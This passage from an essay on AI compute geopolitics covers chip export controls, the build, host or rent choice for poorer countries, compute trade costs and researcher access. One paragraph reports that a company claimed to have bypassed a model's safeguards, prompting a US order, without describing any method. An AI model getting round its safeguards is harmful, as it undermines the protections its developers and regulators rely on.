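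The statistics are weaker than the paper's phrase "robust evidence" suggests. The main model treats the 316 zones as separate pieces of evidence, but zones in the same country share a government, a trade pattern and often an owner, so there are effectively only 37 countries to compare. When the researchers added a term for each country, the three effects kept their direction but none was statistically significant. They prefer the simpler model because their data don't meet the assumptions of the larger one. But the simpler model's residual deviance, a measure of the variation it fails to explain, is 110, when a value near 32 would indicate a good fit. A common correction for this would make the margins of error almost twice as wide, and none of the three effects would then be statistically significant.

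The link with conflict may still be real, since the direction is consistent and the examples are plausible. But the link doesn't show that governments made the choice. Customers in Taiwan may distrust Chinese companies without official encouragement, and a Chinese company may not want to risk investing there.

Particular decisions are better evidence. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved its critical government registries to American clouds, giving up territorial control in exchange for safety. Australia changed its law in 2020 to let the government review, and in extreme cases refuse, foreign investment in critical infrastructure.

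### Export controls on chips and models

The American government has the most control over the third level, because it can decide who may buy Nvidia's chips. Its restrictions kept the H100 out of Chinese cloud regions. It has also used the supply of chips as a bargaining tool to influence which other companies' equipment a host country accepts. Satariano and Mozur describe a deal under the Biden administration in which an Emirati company promised to keep out Chinese technology in exchange for access to technology from Nvidia and Microsoft.

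US rules on exporting advanced chips have changed often. The Biden administration hosted Kenya's president at a state dinner in 2024, but several months later it left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule containing that list, and that month Trump signed deals to give Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates more chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy towards China. It began to review licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200, a successor to the H100, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

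Export controls work best before chips are sold. Chinese companies still run Nvidia chips that they bought before the restrictions, and new rules don't remove them. Richardson and colleagues see an advantage in regulating through operators, who can still cut off a customer after the chips are installed. They also expect export controls to become less effective as other countries find substitutes. African officials have already discussed putting Huawei's chips into existing data centres. "Africa will strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs," Lacina Koné, the head of the intergovernmental body Smart Africa, told Satariano and Mozur.

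In June 2026 the United States applied its export rules to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department had lifted the controls by 1 July (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

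The order's legal basis is uncertain. The department used a procedure in the ordinary export regulations, a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad. But Anthropic complied at once, and customers in the Compute North lost access to the models along with everyone else.

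A country that hosts AI compute can still depend on another country for models, which a map of data centres doesn't show. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia confuses having data centres on its soil with sovereignty, when it relies on the United States for the most capable models. Australia can regulate the data centres in Sydney, but it can't make an American company offer its best model in Australia.

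## Whether countries without AI compute should build, host or rent it

A country with no AI chips for rent can buy its own machines, persuade foreign cloud companies to build data centres there, or rent machines abroad. The best choice depends partly on why the newest chips are in so few places. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two explanations.

One possible explanation for the concentration of training chips in a few places is diffusion: cloud companies install a new chip in their main markets first and reach distant ones later. Another is path dependence, where an early lead reinforces itself. Developers who needed training chips were concentrated in a few places, cloud companies built large clusters for them, and those clusters now attract more developers. A poor country can save money by waiting if diffusion is the full explanation, but waiting won't bring large-scale training to the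 country if path dependence is at work.

The 2023 census fits diffusion fairly well, since the older a chip was, the more cloud regions offered it. By the end of 2024 the number of countries with training chips had grown by seven, though the later census was broader. But a country that gets A100s three years late gets them after the leaders have moved on to H100s, so it can catch up on each chip in turn and still be as far behind the leaders as before.

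Path dependence seems to explain the quantity of chips better. American clusters still had most of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 list, even though AI chips of some kind had spread widely. So a government can probably expect a cloud company to bring it some training chips eventually, but shouldn't expect a large cluster.

### What has to be near its users

Developers can easily train models abroad. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need to be close to one another, but not to the developer. The developer uploads the data, waits days or months, and downloads the finished model, so a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference.

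Inference is different because a user is waiting. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. Nairobi is roughly 12,000 kilometres from Virginia, so a question and its answer take at least 0.12 seconds to travel, and real cables take longer routes. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's essay won't notice that delay. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, lists live speech recognition and robot control as uses that work better with a data centre nearby.

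Laws can also keep computing work inside a country. South Africa's data protection act allows companies to send personal information abroad only with safeguards, which adds work and cost, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026). Such a rule makes renting abroad harder but still possible. A ban on sending health records abroad would leave a hospital dependent on local machines to process them, even if those machines were slow or expensive.

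### The case for building

In *Africa's AI Moment*, the United Nations Development Programme argues that if Africa doesn't own the infrastructure behind its health, farming, finance and education systems, it will "continually pay rent to those who do". Shore Africa's *UN urges Africa to borrow, boost revenue to fund AI infrastructure gap* (2026) reports that the UN's economic commission for Africa has urged governments to pay for the infrastructure by borrowing, collecting more tax, and drawing on pension and sovereign wealth funds. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* calls on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to make AI infrastructure a core part of their lending.

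Governments may also fear losing their researchers. The United States is the top destination for AI talent, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but that doesn't show how many people move there for access to chips rather than for salaries.

How much a country would have to spend depends on what it wants to build. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the usual scale for the most advanced models, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Matching older models is far cheaper, because better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a reduction of more than 20 times in three years. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

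A middle-income country could afford to train a useful national model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) modelled training projects in Brazil and Mexico and found that neither export controls nor existing power connections would stop them, but that the cost was realistic only with sufficiently efficient hardware. Larger clusters would require major upgrades to the national grids.

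The UNDP's argument about rent has a weakness, though, because a government that buys AI chips still sends most of the money abroad. Nearly every country has to import the chips, and they wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the government has to send money abroad again to replace them. T20 Brasil, the 2024 forum of think tanks advising the G20, warns that public money for compute comes at the expense of health care and education.

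### The case for hosting foreign data centres

A government can avoid most of that bill by getting foreign companies to build. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the countries hosting the build-out "will shape the future of AI", though its paper appeals to democracies in general and isn't about poor countries. Malaysia and Thailand have attracted hyperscalers by making their rules clearer, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which lists faster services, jobs and a stronger local AI industry among the possible benefits.

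Data centres may create few permanent jobs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a $300 million US government investment in the company Africa Data Centres created about 100 direct jobs. Governments also give up revenue to compete for investors. India, for example, has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers. Data centres can also be targets in wartime. Iranian drones damaged hyperscale cloud facilities in the Gulf in March 2026.

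Countries with cheap electricity might hope to earn money by selling computing power to the rest of the world. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, tested this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. He started with the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, made up of hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. He removed energy subsidies from the figures, because subsidised power only looks cheap. He then capped each country's capacity and added the costs of selling to a buyer elsewhere. In simplified form:

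delivered price = production cost × latency factor × trust factor

The latency factor is 1 for training, because distance doesn't matter, and rises for inference with the delay between the two countries. The trust factor, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium, is the extra cost of buying from a country whose government or laws the buyer doesn't trust.

The cost of producing computing differs by only 12% to 20% between countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of that cost, and everyone pays roughly the world price for it, so cheap power reduces only a small part of the bill. Suppose a country can produce computing 15% more cheaply than a rich buyer can at home, but the buyer's distrust adds the equivalent of 20% to the price. The delivered price is then 0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02 times the price at home, so the buyer chooses domestic computing. In Lokshin's model, such distrust eliminates nearly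 all of the developing countries' potential exports to OECD members.

Interest rates also matter more than electricity. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than an American hyperscaler does, a $25,000 chip costs it an extra $2,500 a year, or about $0.29 per GPU-hour over the year's 8,760 hours. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

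Actual investment fits the model's general conclusion. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment in data centres, and their costs are in the middle of the ranking.

The exact numbers are less reliable, because Lokshin estimated some inputs himself. His *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that these include each country's data centre capacity and part of an index of grid reliability. That index also includes a score for the quality of government, so some of the importance of institutions may come from the way he built the data. The package lists no survey of buyers or record of prices that would measure the trust factor directly. The paper's question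 is also about exports, and a data centre that can't compete for American customers might still be worth having for local hospitals, or for a government that wants to inspect it.

Physical conditions alone would favour more countries. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where data centres would go if companies moved them to suit energy, water and land. Latin America and the Arabian Peninsula are among the regions that would gain most. The difference between the two models roughly indicates how much depends on finance and trust.

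### The case for renting and for sharing

Developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers," Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The bank wants them to adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local needs, and only later try to advance the technology. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion from public finances, noting that debts are already high, that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly, and that helping businesses use AI is achievable.

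Renting can cost less than buying when chips would often sit idle. Suppose a GPU costs $25,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent. Ignoring power and staff, buying pays off after 12,500 hours, or about 17 months of constant use. If local users keep the chip busy only a fifth of the time, it takes seven years, and by then the chip is old. The World Bank calls data centres without enough skilled users or affordable energy "stranded infrastructure". For heavy, steady users, buying is cheaper. The bank's *Compute* chapter lists high long-run costs, dependence on one provider's software and charges for moving data out among the drawbacks of the cloud.

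Governments can directly subsidise renting compute. Singapore gives small firms, start-ups and researchers credits to spend with approved providers. Several Chinese cities give AI start-ups vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $140,000 would rent eight GPUs for a year.

Renting leaves a country exposed to foreign suppliers. It also leaves the country exposed to foreign governments, as the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa has spoken of striking a deal with whoever can supply chips, so he seems less worried about who owns them than about getting any.

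Countries can keep machines busier by sharing them. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) recommends that countries of the Global South build joint infrastructure, and the UN's advisory body on AI has called for "federated access" to compute, according to Lawfare. But the partners have to agree on who pays, whose jobs run first, and whose law covers the data. Estonia solved the legal problem for its backup data with a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that has the rights of a conventional embassy. A shared AI cluster would be harder to arrange, because several governments would want time on the same chips.

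### Three public programmes

India, the European Union and South Africa have each tried to give local users cheaper access, in quite different ways.

India's government pays private companies to make GPUs available. Syed and colleagues count 34,381 GPUs at 14 cloud providers under the IndiaAI Mission. Brookings gives about 18,000, which is probably an earlier figure. The government decides who gets access and at what price, and it subsidises domestic start-ups, researchers and universities. In late 2025 it advertised a price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per GPU-hour. Providers average fewer than 2,500 GPUs each, so the pool suits many modest projects better than one very large training run.

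The EU and its member states jointly own supercomputers. Finland's national computing centre runs one of them, LUMI, which has 11,912 GPUs. Academics can apply for free time for open research, and the EU offers start-ups and small firms free time for AI projects. Because users compete through applications rather than price, a start-up that needs chips the same day may still prefer a commercial cloud.

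South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing is the closest of the three to a regional pool. It is publicly owned and gives computing time to researchers and institutions across the 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community. Brookings presents it as a model but does not say how many AI chips the centre has or what they cost to use, so its success is hard to judge.

The number of chips is a poor basis for ranking these programmes. A better measure would be how many GPU-hours people used, how long they waited, and how many applicants were turned away. India's pool is the largest of the three by chip count, but without those figures we can't tell whether it provides the most computing in practice.

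### Energy and water

Local machines also need local electricity and cooling. Syed and colleagues estimated the electricity use and carbon emissions of a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which is small by hyperscale standards. The chips and their servers would draw 1.31 megawatts, and cooling and other losses in a less efficient building would raise the total to 2.35 megawatts. Running all year, the building would use about 20,600 megawatt-hours. They multiplied this by the average emissions of each country's grid to estimate the cluster's carbon emissions there.

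| Location | Carbon dioxide per year (tons) | Water with evaporative cooling (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 14,330 | 32.0 |
| India | 13,795 | 22.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9,624 | 34.3 |
| Kenya | 1,964 | 13.7 |
| Oregon | 1,647 | – |
| Sweden | 412 | – |

Renting in Sweden instead of building in Bangladesh would cut emissions by a factor of 35. The real difference could be larger, because the calculation assumes that the Swedish data center is as inefficient as the Bangladeshi one. But Kenya's figure is close to Oregon's, so this is an argument against dirty grids more than against building in poor countries.

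Water use depends heavily on the cooling technology. Immersion cooling, which places the servers in a bath of fluid, would cut the Emirati figure from 34.3 million litres to about 0.6 million. These are rough estimates based on national or regional averages. A cluster with low emissions can still strain a weak grid, and 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa already have no electricity.

### What local chips would do for researchers

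Arguments for national compute often mention researchers first. Many later papers repeat the figure in the title of Tsado and Lee's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (2024), a guest post for the UNDP. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, an African AI organisation, and Lee founded Zindi, a data science platform. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) adds that the other 95% rely on limited free tools, and that African researchers wait six days for a cycle of experiments that takes 30 minutes in G7 countries.

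If the figures are even roughly right, most of the delay must come from having too few chips or too little money to rent them. Distance adds only a fraction of a second to each exchange, or some hours to a large upload over a poor connection. A new cloud region in Nairobi that charged the same prices as one in Frankfurt would therefore do little about either shortage.

Academics in richer countries can also struggle to get computing power, even in the United States, which has more AI compute than any other country. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues showed in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that university-only teams had become rarer in the research that needs the most computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies were producing nearly 90% of notable AI models by 2024. It also cites a survey of academics in which the typical respondent could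 use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no cloud budget. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) quotes a professor at an American college that had no cluster, only four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer.

Several other barriers could matter in poorer countries, and a local cloud region would help with only some of them.

| Barrier | Would a local commercial region help? |
|---|---|
| Distance | Yes, mostly for live services and large data transfers |
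| Price | Only if it charged less or the government paid part of the bill |
| Payment in dollars | Only if it billed in local currency |
| Rules against exporting data | Yes |
| Lack of skills | Not without training |

There is little evidence on how much each barrier matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that cloud prices in dollars expose users to swings in their own currency, and that most research looks at barriers one at a time. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a university teacher complained that there was no money for GPUs and that most computers were too old for modern models. A junior developer at a company missed a deadline because they had never used GPUs in practice. Both problems started with a shortage of machines, but the developer would still have lacked experience after the machines arrived.

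*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) surveyed people in several countries about AI education. About half named fees and the cost of materials as obstacles, and more than a third named poor or expensive internet access. The survey was about taking courses, so it doesn't show what limits people already doing research.

None of these studies separates the effects of distance, price, payment, data rules and skills on the same group of researchers. South Africa would be a good place to try, because cloud companies added regions with AI chips there between the two censuses. Researchers could compare what academics spent, ran and published before and after the chips arrived, both in South Africa and in a similar country that got none.
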